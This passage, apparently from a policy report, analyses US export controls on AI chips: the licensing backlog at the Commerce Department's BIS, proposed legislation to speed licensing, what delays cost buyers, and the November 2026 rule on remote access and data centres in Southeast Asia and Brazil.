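That overstates the cost, because an investor who builds a data centre in Texas still owns it. The true cost is the return the investor gives up by not putting the money somewhere better. Suppose a Gulf fund has to match a $10 billion project with investment in the United States, where it earns 6% a year instead of the 8% it could have earned elsewhere. The condition costs it $200 million a year, which is substantial but far less than another $10 billion. A sovereign wealth fund that already wanted American data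 centres might lose nothing. A company that has to borrow the money, or can barely finance one data centre, might have to give up its project.

Bilateral deals favour buyers with capital and political influence because access depends more on what a government can offer Washington. Under the quota system, a poorer country would at least have known how many chips it could buy without offering anything in return.

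### Export promotion and the 2026 draft

To promote American AI abroad, the administration also created the American AI Exports Program under a July 2025 executive order. The programme invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for particular countries or regions. The International Trade Administration's *AI Exports Program RFI* (2025) says each proposal must explain who will build, own and run the data centres and what federal support it needs. Proposals must also comply with export controls, so joining the programme does not replace a licence.

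Financing could come from the Export–Import Bank, a government agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods. If it lends below market rates, American taxpayers bear part of the buyer's cost, the reverse of what happened in the Gulf. It is too early to say whether this has produced much. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported in 2026 that the government had not disclosed the first round's funding or which groups had applied.

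Meanwhile, officials drafted another worldwide licensing system, which the Commerce Department sent to other agencies in late February 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get quick approval. Buyers for medium-sized projects would need clearance before applying, and would have to disclose their business activities and let American officials inspect the site. Anyone installing 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would probably need an agreement between governments and would have to invest in American infrastructure.

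The draft was looser than the Biden rule on quantity but set harsher conditions. A thousand GB300s have more than twice the computing power of the Biden rule's exemption for small orders, and 200,000 have more than twice an approved operator's 2027 quota. Tom's Hardware expected buyers in Europe and Asia to face the investment requirement as well, and the Biden rule had no comparable requirement for anyone. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, making it the second worldwide system Washington had abandoned in under a year. An official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

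### Security terms, other suppliers and independent compute

Several governments accepted American security terms after May 2025, but outside the Gulf it is hard to attribute this to chip licences. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security requirements in line with American ones. By then no EU member faced a quota, and the EU's more urgent reason to agree was to limit American tariffs.

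Malaysia's position was similar. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement under which, according to the Washington consultancy ML Strategies, Malaysian companies committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aerospace equipment and data-centre equipment. This suggests that Malaysia was not turning away from American technology, though such commitments are easier to announce than to carry out. The agreement also gave Malaysia little lasting security, because BIS imposed a new licence requirement on the country thirteen months later.

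Only Malaysia showed interest in a Chinese supplier, and only briefly. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that planned to use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. A week earlier, on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS had issued guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Countries that stayed with Nvidia after that may have been satisfied with its chips or afraid of penalties. Huawei also had too few chips to fill large orders from them. Even if governments had decided to switch, it would be too soon to expect much change, since Europe's satellite makers took years to replace American components.

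Allies have put more effort into building their own data centres. In February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule appeared, the EU announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres open to European companies and researchers. A French consortium called AION has made a $10 billion bid to build one. European governments would probably have spent much of this money without the rule, although the timing fits a reaction to it. The EU had begun a programme of smaller public AI centres in 2024, before any European country faced a quota, and governments also worried about relying on American cloud companies and falling behind in AI generally.

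The gigafactories will also depend largely on American chips. They can reduce Europe's dependence on Amazon and Microsoft, but they leave it just as exposed to an American licensing decision. Each is supposed to hold about 100,000 advanced chips. If the Diffusion Rule had survived, a gigafactory in Poland would have needed far more chips than the national quota allowed, and its owner would have had to meet American security conditions to get them.

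## The licence backlog of 2025 and 2026

G42 and Humain waited six months for approval of chip purchases that Washington and their own governments had already announced, and Nvidia's H200 licences for China took about as long. Such delays are a burden separate from the rule itself. Exporters can work under a strict rule if officials answer within a month, but a year's wait can ruin a sale even when the rule is mild. A government could shorten the wait without approving sales to any buyer it now refuses.

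### From application to decision

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the official timetable. BIS has nine days for a first review, after which it can refer the application to other departments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists these as Defense, Energy and State. The departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

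BIS must settle a licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The count pauses only in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. An application still undecided after the deadline is not automatically approved and stays in the queue.

The system also depends on the committees doing their work, because there is no other way to decide a disputed application. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked BIS whether the licensing committees were still meeting regularly.

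### How long exporters waited

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. Most of the slowdown in the official figures therefore came before the Trump administration took office. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, which makes this easy to miss.

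Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip trade body, said that licences for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, compares this figure with the 38-day average for fiscal 2023. But the 38-day average covers all products and destinations. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips for allies need a licence only if they have a possible use in missiles or the buyer is on an American blacklist, so these applications may be harder to assess than most.

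CSIS surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. Of those who answered the question, 56% said their licence reviews averaged more than 180 days, and 33% said more than 300. Another 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats quote the first two figures as 58% and 31%. CSIS's percentages fit 27 answers and the Democrats' fit 26, so a single company could account for the difference.

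The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed companies in July 2026 and also got 31 responses. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66% had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. These figures count any company with at least one slow application, even if fifty others were prompt, so they cannot be compared with BIS's average.

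Trade bodies distributed both surveys, and companies chose whether to answer. A company whose application has been stuck for a year has more reason to respond than one that got its licence in three weeks. The trade bodies did not fund or design the CSIS survey, which guards against slanted questions but does not affect who replies. Some companies may also have answered both surveys, so the two may not be independent evidence.

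The official average and the surveys can both be right. If 5% of applications took 300 days and the rest took about 50, the average would still be 62 days. BIS also averages only the applications it has processed, so one that has been pending for a year does not raise the figure until BIS processes it.

Some evidence suggests that the backlog of undecided applications grew. Bloomberg's sources said that the number of processed licences fell by about 25% in 2025, while applications fell by 15%. If BIS kept pace with new applications in 2024, the backlog grew by about 4,000 in 2025. This is a rough guess because the sources were anonymous and the two percentages came from different people.

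### Lost sales

More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays. Of those that gave a value for their delayed exports, 76% put it above $10 million, which the percentages suggest is 13 companies out of 17. One reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier. Many of these exports may still go ahead.

The evidence on sales lost to competitors is weaker. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 73% reported losing sales to Chinese competitors, and 36% put their losses from delays at tens of millions of dollars or more. All the percentages in this part of the survey match fractions of eleven (73% is 8/11 and 36% is 4/11), so they may describe as few as eleven companies. Neither survey separates AI chips from other products.

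The delays also affect research inside the United States. An American company needs a "deemed export" licence before it can share controlled technology with certain foreign employees, even if they work in California and no chip leaves the country. When the licence is delayed, the company loses months of an engineer's work. About a third of the companies that answered Zheng's question about these licences complained of delays, and some said they had trouble recruiting foreign staff or staffing research projects.

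### Why reviews slowed

BIS had 101 fewer employees by early 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19%. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, also links slower processing to staff turnover. But if applications fell by 15% while staff fell by 19%, each remaining employee had only about 5% more to handle, which would not explain waits of six months.

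Lost experience probably did more damage. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in the unit that handles licences changed hands after the start of 2025. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing left, as did at least 15 licensing officers. Exporters told CSIS that BIS lacked people who understood chips well enough. The remaining staff also had new work, including investigations to support the president's tariffs.

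Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although new controls on China and Russia had added greatly to its work. BIS officials told the GAO that unstable funding discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual budget. The growing workload may help explain why the average rose between 2023 and 2024, before the staff losses.

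The worst bottleneck seems to be review by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Several people told Bloomberg that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual ones. BIS processes about 120 applications each working day, so spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, one current and two former BIS employees gave NPR a similar account and attributed his caution to fear of making a wrong decision.

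Officials have also lacked a settled policy to apply. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-leads the CSIS programme behind the survey, told NPR that the administration was torn between restricting exports and promoting them. She dates the problem to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025. Several exporters in the survey said that applications to export to China seemed to stop at the final stage while BIS's leaders decided on a policy.

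Companies that counted China among their main markets reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other seven companies. Seven is a small sample, but 135 days is still well over the limit, and indecision about China does not explain it.

### The department's reply

BIS denies that it is slow, pointing out that 62 days is well below the limit and close to the 2024 average, even though a 43-day government shutdown interrupted reviews late in 2025. The shutdown is a fair excuse. If reviews had stopped completely, everyone already in the queue would have waited 43 days longer, and people who applied during the shutdown would have waited about half that on average. This would have raised the average wait for the year's applications by roughly nine days.

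The person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that closer control from the top had not caused a backlog. Bloomberg also reports that BIS licensing officers were told in early 2025 to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted months, but Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause. A complete stop of several months is hard to reconcile with an average that barely rose, unless many of the delayed applications were still undecided at the end of the year.

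The White House says in its defence that officials used to approve licences too readily. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American exporters need permission to supply. BIS granted 16 such licences from April to December 2025. BIS also has good reason to look closely at buyers outside China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

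Investigating buyers seems unlikely to account for most of the wait. BIS made 54 checks before shipment in fiscal 2025, about one for every 560 applications it processed that calendar year. Officials can learn a good deal from documents and intelligence without visiting anyone, but BIS would probably have made many more checks if the extra months had gone into investigations.

### The 90-day bill

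In April 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced a bill to speed up licensing. In their announcement, they described it as directing BIS to decide within 90 days, but U.S. Congress' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) states only that the commerce secretary "should" do so. Existing rules already require a decision or a referral to the president within 90 days, and a 2018 law urges BIS to finish most applications within 30. If there is no decision after 120 days, the bill states that the secretary "shall" tell the applicant why.

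Its reporting requirements would probably do more. Every quarter, BIS would have to give Congress the average and median processing times by country and product type, and the number of applications pending for 90 days or more. It would not have to publish anything. Those figures would settle much of the argument between BIS and the exporters. The GAO would also audit the review process.

A deadline can make matters worse if officials meet it by refusing applications they have not had time to understand or by returning them without a decision. The bill partly guards against this by requiring BIS to report refusals and returned applications separately from approvals.

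The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 on April 22 to send the bill to the full House, the latest action listed on LegiScan's tracking page, *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows that Meeks also offered the text in June as an amendment to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. Neither step makes the bill law. Republican Kevin Cramer and Democrat Andy Kim have introduced a separate Senate bill on how BIS administers licences, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Cramer's office.

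BIS could also hire more people. Its budget rose by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement, with little for licensing. The agency aimed to have 100 more staff by July. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### What a six-month delay costs

Both surveys questioned sellers, so the cost to a buyer of AI chips has to be calculated separately. Suppose a licence delays a company's $30 million order of 1,000 chips by 180 days. The company loses 4.32 million chip-hours (1,000 × 180 × 24), worth $8.64 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s in 2024. Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, and each extra dollar an hour adds $4.32 million to the loss.

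The buyer also saves money while it waits. A chip with its share of the server and cooling might draw 1.3 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the buyer pays on delivery, it keeps its $30 million for another 180 days, which is worth about $1.5 million at 10% a year. It may also be able to switch to a newer model. In the second column of figures, the assumed gain from switching is 10% more computing power for the same money, which is worth $3 million on this order.

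| | Same chips, $ million | Newer chips, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of the lost time | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Electricity saved | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Return on money not yet spent | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| Better hardware | 0 | −3.00 |
| Net cost of the delay | 6.60 | 3.60 |

On these assumptions, the delay costs the buyer as much as a price rise of 12% to 22%. At $3 an hour, the equivalent rise would be 26% to 36%. Even if the buyer gets the same chips, the cost is a little lower than the first column shows, because the chips will also stop working 180 days later. The reduction is small because old chips earn much less than new ones.

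The rental price is a good measure of a buyer's loss only if the buyer can rent similar chips elsewhere, in which case it loses at most the rent. Otherwise it may lose much more, if a product or a team of engineers was waiting for the chips.

If Nvidia sells the chips to someone else in the meantime, most of the 4.32 million chip-hours still get used. But in the CSIS survey, 42% of companies reported extra costs for holding stock, so at least some delayed goods sat idle.

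### Which buyers can wait

A hyperscaler can usually wait for a licence because it has data centres in many countries, so it can run the work in one and send the next shipment of chips to another. A company replacing chips that still work can keep using the old ones, and a government whose data centre is still under construction may lose nothing from the delay.

A GPU-cloud operator, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, is in a much worse position if it has borrowed to pay in advance. At 12% interest, a $30 million loan costs it about $1.8 million over a 180-day wait, while the chips earn nothing. It may also owe customers penalties or lose their business. A start-up with enough cash for a year could spend half of it before its chips arrive.

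Several companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. Small exporters are less able to afford this, and they hardly appear in the survey, since 94% of the companies surveyed had more than 500 employees.

Delays do more harm when buyers cannot predict them. A buyer who knows that a licence takes six months can order six months early and avoid most of the cost in the table. If the wait could be anywhere from one month to twelve, ordering early risks chips arriving before there is a building to put them in. In the CSIS survey, 85% of companies said they now allowed for licensing delays when planning sales. Reliable estimates and status updates would therefore help even if BIS worked no faster.

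For buyers whom BIS would eventually approve, faster processing would remove most of the harm without any change to the rules. Cutting a 180-day wait to 90 days halves the harm, and cutting it to 30 days removes five-sixths of it. Some exporters told CSIS that most allied countries finish their reviews within 60 days, so a 60-day standard is not unreasonable.

Chinese buyers would gain less. More licensing officers won't help if BIS's leaders are holding applications because they have not decided what to allow. A quick decision might also be a refusal, though even that has some value, because the buyer can then look elsewhere and the seller can offer the chips to someone else.

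The queue may also get longer. Holland & Knight explain that many buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed licences for advanced chips since November 19, 2026. Unless BIS adds licensing staff or its leaders stop reviewing routine cases, the same officials will have to handle these applications along with everyone else's.

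## The November 2026 rule for data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil

On November 19, 2026, BIS published a rule with two parts. The first requires a licence for many buyers of AI chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The second applies worldwide to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS issued both parts as an interim final rule, so they took effect immediately, before public comment. In early December the rule was two weeks old, and most claims about its cost were still forecasts.

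### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad and use them over the internet, which is called remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules because the customer never receives a chip. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

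The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or 200 GB300s, at 60,000 TPP each. WilmerHale calls this notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let an exporter send more than twice as much without a licence. A Chinese company could still use 760 H100s to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months, but a laboratory training a leading model today would probably need far more chips.

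The limit covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear whether an operator must add together the chips rented by separate Chinese customers. If ten of them rent 100 H100s each, the operator needs a licence only if the rule requires adding them together.

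Chips that arrived legally years ago can also need a licence. If their owner starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. A foreign-made server containing Nvidia chips is also subject to American export controls, however small the American share of its value. Satellite makers faced much the same problem with American components.

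The rule requires suppliers to find out how a data centre checks who its clients are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. The rule also covers, for example, a Japanese company that rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms to get this information.

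Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. The rule doesn't define "significant". If BIS took its average of 62 days, an operator that applied on the first day would have a decision four weeks before the deadline, but most of the exporters who answered CSIS's question reported waits of more than 180 days. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that BIS will consider these applications case by case.

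BIS also maintains that some of this renting was already illegal. It now reads an older control as covering any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That would keep a partner just below the older control's threshold. But a partner that used the whole 49% would exceed the new limit with a small data centre of about 410 GB300s.

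The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. The exemption applies only if restricted customers use the computing power for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could keep renting chips to rank videos, but would lose the exemption if it also ran a chatbot on them.

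The requirement for the five countries instead depends on where the chips are going and applies however the buyer uses them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The first reports were due on December 1. The table shows how the two requirements combine for non-Chinese buyers, leaving aside recommender systems.

| Buyer | In the five countries | In Japan, for example |
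|---|---|---|
| American company below the limit for restricted customers | No licence, monthly report | No licence |
| Other company below the limit | Licence | No licence |
| Any company above the limit | Licence | Licence |

### Evidence of renting and diversion

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. That covers both renting chips, which the industry took to be mostly legal, and diversion, which means illegally passing chips on to a forbidden user. The rule describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

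There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies rent chips abroad on a large scale. In October the Institute for Progress estimated that such chips would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, according to a Deutsche Welle report relayed by UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of those chips were in Southeast Asia, or 18% of China's total computing power. The think tank expected the rented share to reach 31% a year later. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese AI companies stand to lose more from this rule than anyone in the five countries, as Washington intends. The rule would affect projects like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the White House says was trained in Thailand.

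It is harder to say how many chips smugglers have diverted. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer. On November 24, BIS put it and six related companies on the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade minister said his government had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally.

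Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*) that most reported cases of chip diversion in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. This supports extra checks in the region, but it doesn't show what fraction of chips were diverted. Trade figures are a poor guide too, because many of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to its prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The licence therefore burdens every local buyer to prevent an unknown number of diversions.

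### Local operators and their American competitors

The five-country licence particularly burdens local companies that want to own chips. Hendrichs lists telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects among them, along with Singapore traders who buy servers and ship them on. The new rule also ended the exemption for small orders, so it is stricter than the Diffusion Rule for a small Malaysian company with no Chinese customers.

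Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian GPU-cloud operator each order 1,000 chips for $30 million, to install in neighbouring buildings in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Microsoft's supplier files a report and the chips arrive, but the Malaysian company needs a licence. Under the earlier assumptions about delayed orders, a 62-day wait costs it about $2.3 million, or 8% of the price.

The Malaysian company will find it hard to pass this cost on. Nvidia has no reason to cut its price when it can sell the chips elsewhere, and customers who dislike a higher rent can switch to Microsoft nearby. Exempting some competitors therefore makes it harder for the others to recover their costs. In the formula for incidence, the operator is now the seller. Suppose its supply elasticity is 1 and its customers' demand elasticity is 10, because they can switch so easily. Customers then bear 1 / (1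 + 10), or 9%, of the cost, and the operator bears the other 91%. These elasticities are invented, and customers would bear more of the cost if the American clouds were full.

BIS has sensible reasons for the exemption. It can audit and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, and requiring a licence for every Amazon or Google shipment would lengthen an already long queue. American companies still need a licence, as others do, to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. But the exemption depends on the buyer's nationality, so a Malaysian telecoms company that has never had a Chinese client needs permission when an American company new to the business does not.

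National AI projects can avoid the licence by renting from an American cloud. That may be enough for a company that just wants to use AI. But a government that is buying its own chips to depend less on foreign clouds would defeat that purpose by renting. In Hendrichs's words, what suffers is "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits".

Borrowing may also become more expensive. The licence covers transfers within a country, so a bank that seizes chips from a bankrupt Malaysian operator may need American permission to sell them to another Malaysian company. Chips that are hard to resell make poor security for a loan. Dechert advises lenders to consider this resale risk and to check how far a project's income depends on customers it might not be allowed to serve.

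### Chip designers in Israel and elsewhere

The rule also affects companies that design advanced chips and pay others to make them. A factory or packaging company now needs a licence to hand over certain chips, wherever they are going, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight explain that only designers from Taiwan or a list of favoured countries can become authorised. Israel is the most notable country left off the list, and its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

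Factories have to presume that an advanced processor is an AI chip for data centres, and Morrison Foerster note that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. An Israeli start-up designing a processor for network equipment could therefore have its only product held up while the factory applies for a licence, even though the start-up makes nothing the rule targets.

This part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to order chips through front companies, which is how Representative Moolenaar says Huawei obtained processors from Taiwan. No figures exist yet for what this requirement costs legitimate chip designers. Large designers are more likely to have approval already, so the cost probably falls mostly on young companies.

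### What happened in the first weeks

The most striking share-price fall came the week before BIS released the rule. In the week of November 10, YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data-centre business is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value, about $1.3 billion. Nvidia's chief executive resigned that week over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive, and investors were worried about how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed used. They also expected new American controls, so the coming rule may account for part of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

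The reports on financing have the same problem. Before the rule came out, Malaysian bankers told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled. Two weeks later, the newspaper's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* quoted a banker in Kuala Lumpur who had put new deals on hold and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. These bankers spoke anonymously and did not list the deals, but they know whether they are lending, so their accounts are better evidence than an analyst's opinion about what lenders might do.

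Three companies also postponed raising money. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, and Firmus Grid, an Australian one, paused their stock-market listings. AirTrunk, which has more than 420 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, delayed a $1.5 billion property trust. None of the three is known to have blamed the rule, and the delays may have had other causes.

Approvals of data-centre investment in Malaysia were already slowing before the rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion by the end of September, though the second figure includes cloud projects. That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half. A few big projects can move these totals a lot, so the slowdown may mean little. Even so, a poor fourth quarter would not by itself be evidence that the rule reduced investment.

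Forecasts suggest a small effect on Malaysia's economy as a whole. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects the country to lose more than any other in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of construction would reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even this loss would be hard to notice nationally, though the disruption could still ruin an individual operator.

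Kenanga and RHB, two Malaysian investment banks, expect little effect on construction companies because their main clients are American hyperscalers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that Kenanga thinks American companies that cannot build fast enough at home may bring more work to Malaysia. That work would soften the effect on the national figures even as local cloud companies lost business.

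### How much capacity depends on Chinese customers

DBS, a Singapore bank, estimates that the five countries have about 5.5 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity, or 7% to 9% of the world's. Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts and Singapore 1.6, which leaves roughly 2.5 for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil together. These figures include every kind of data centre, and much of the capacity stores files or runs websites on ordinary processors, which the rule doesn't cover.

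People in the Malaysian industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Industry and government sources also told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, which has about 60% of Malaysia's data centres. If those data centres are average in size, ByteDance alone would account for about 54% of the country's capacity, so the two estimates are compatible.

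The share that needs a new licence could be much smaller. A source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok had taken less than 40% of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used ordinary processors there. Chips that only recommend videos would also be exempt. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Any figure for Malaysia's exposure is a guess until the ministry has those details.

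Estimates of future losses are even less certain. By June, data centres in Malaysia had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of electricity, about 30% of it for companies linked to the United States. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports that the users of the rest are "less clear", so the remaining 5.9 gigawatts are an upper limit on the capacity exposed to the rule.

A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. But he also explained that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed, to lock in a low price. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres could draw up to 23.5 gigawatts, nearly seventeen times what the country's data centres use now. Much of this capacity was never going to be built, so its cancellation should not be attributed to the rule.

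When a Chinese tenant leaves, the loss depends on how quickly the operator finds a new customer and at what price. An operator renting out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each earns $17.5 million a year. If it immediately finds a new customer at $1.60, it loses $3.5 million a year, but the new customer gets cheaper computing. Local start-ups that rent their chips could benefit. If the chips stand idle for three months, $4.4 million worth of computing is wasted.

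In Singapore, where the government rations space for data centres, landlords should easily find replacement tenants. Digital Realty, an American operator with 50 megawatts to let, told The Business Times that so many companies wanted the space it had to choose between them. It may prefer tenants who can import chips easily, so displaced customers would lose more than the landlord. Keppel expects no significant effect because American hyperscalers have already taken most of its Singapore capacity. But CGS International, a broker, thinks the next round of construction there could be delayed.

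Malaysia has built faster and has more Chinese tenants, so more of its buildings could stand empty. YTL says the rule does not affect its co-location business, in which tenants bring their own chips and pay for space, power and cooling. The tenant would need the licence, but a landlord can still lose its rent if the tenant doesn't get one.

Brazilian companies need the same licence and face the same exempt American competitors. But nearly all the early evidence comes from Malaysia and Singapore, whose markets grew partly on Chinese demand, so Brazil's losses may be different.

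### Responses from Malaysia, Singapore and China

Malaysia has so far moved closer to the United States, although David Black, a Singapore consultant, warned that a total ban on chip exports would push friendly countries towards China. Johari told operators that if they were not prepared to follow American rules, they "should not operate in Malaysia". His ministry is drafting a law that would make data centres declare their chips that are subject to American export controls. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reported that Malaysia would advise operators not to host any of the seven companies.

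Malaysia's cooperation is real, though it may be weak evidence of goodwill. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and further licence requirements, and Malaysia sells a great deal to the United States. Malaysia had also been tightening its own controls since July 2025, when it began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. On November 25 it was still asking Washington to explain parts of the rule that Malaysian companies already had to obey.

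Singapore has begun talks with the United States about trusted access for its companies. Wong offered to help American officials check companies and see where imported chips are installed. If this leads to an exemption, Singapore will have accepted inspections in exchange for chips, much as G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get them. But Singapore complained on November 12 that American officials had given it little help with its own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

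Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law, and Thailand has not fully put its own into effect, according to Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Passing such laws might reduce diversion more than a licence does, because local customs officers could then stop chips from leaving. But passing them would take years, and the rule does not guarantee that a country that reforms will come off the list.

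Beijing condemned the rule and said it would "take the necessary steps to safeguard its legitimate interests", but did not commit to any specific measure. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, Leah Fahy of Capital Economics, a research company, suggested that China might first appeal to President Trump, who was about to visit, and then restrict exports of critical minerals. Such restrictions would hurt manufacturers in many countries that have no connection with AI data centres, but they are still only a forecast and should not be counted among the rule's costs.

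### What could still change

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer sends none of these to the customer. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to cloud computing, but the bill did not become law. WilmerHale take BIS's support for the bill as a sign that it thought it needed new powers, which an operator could point out in court.

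BIS can answer that the rule controls the chips and what their owners do with them after export, as end-use controls have long done. That argument looks strongest for new shipments but is weaker for a foreign company that bought its chips legally and has only changed its customers. In a very unusual announcement, BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests the government was divided over it.

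Congress could settle the question in the annual defence bill, due in December, which Fahy expected to include further limits on remote access. The Commerce Department can also add countries to the list of five, so a data-centre company that moves its plans to Vietnam or the Philippines, for example, might still need a licence.

Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggest commenting on the 12 million limit and on how operators must add up linked data centres. Existing data centres with Chinese customers will need their licences just four weeks later, so the comments would help them only if BIS revised the rule very quickly.

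## University and small-company researchers

Critics of chip licensing often say it hurts universities and start-ups because they have little money and no export lawyers. Hardly any of them buy enough chips to train a dangerous model, so any burden licensing places on them adds very little security. But most of their difficulty in getting compute has other causes.

### How many chips academics have

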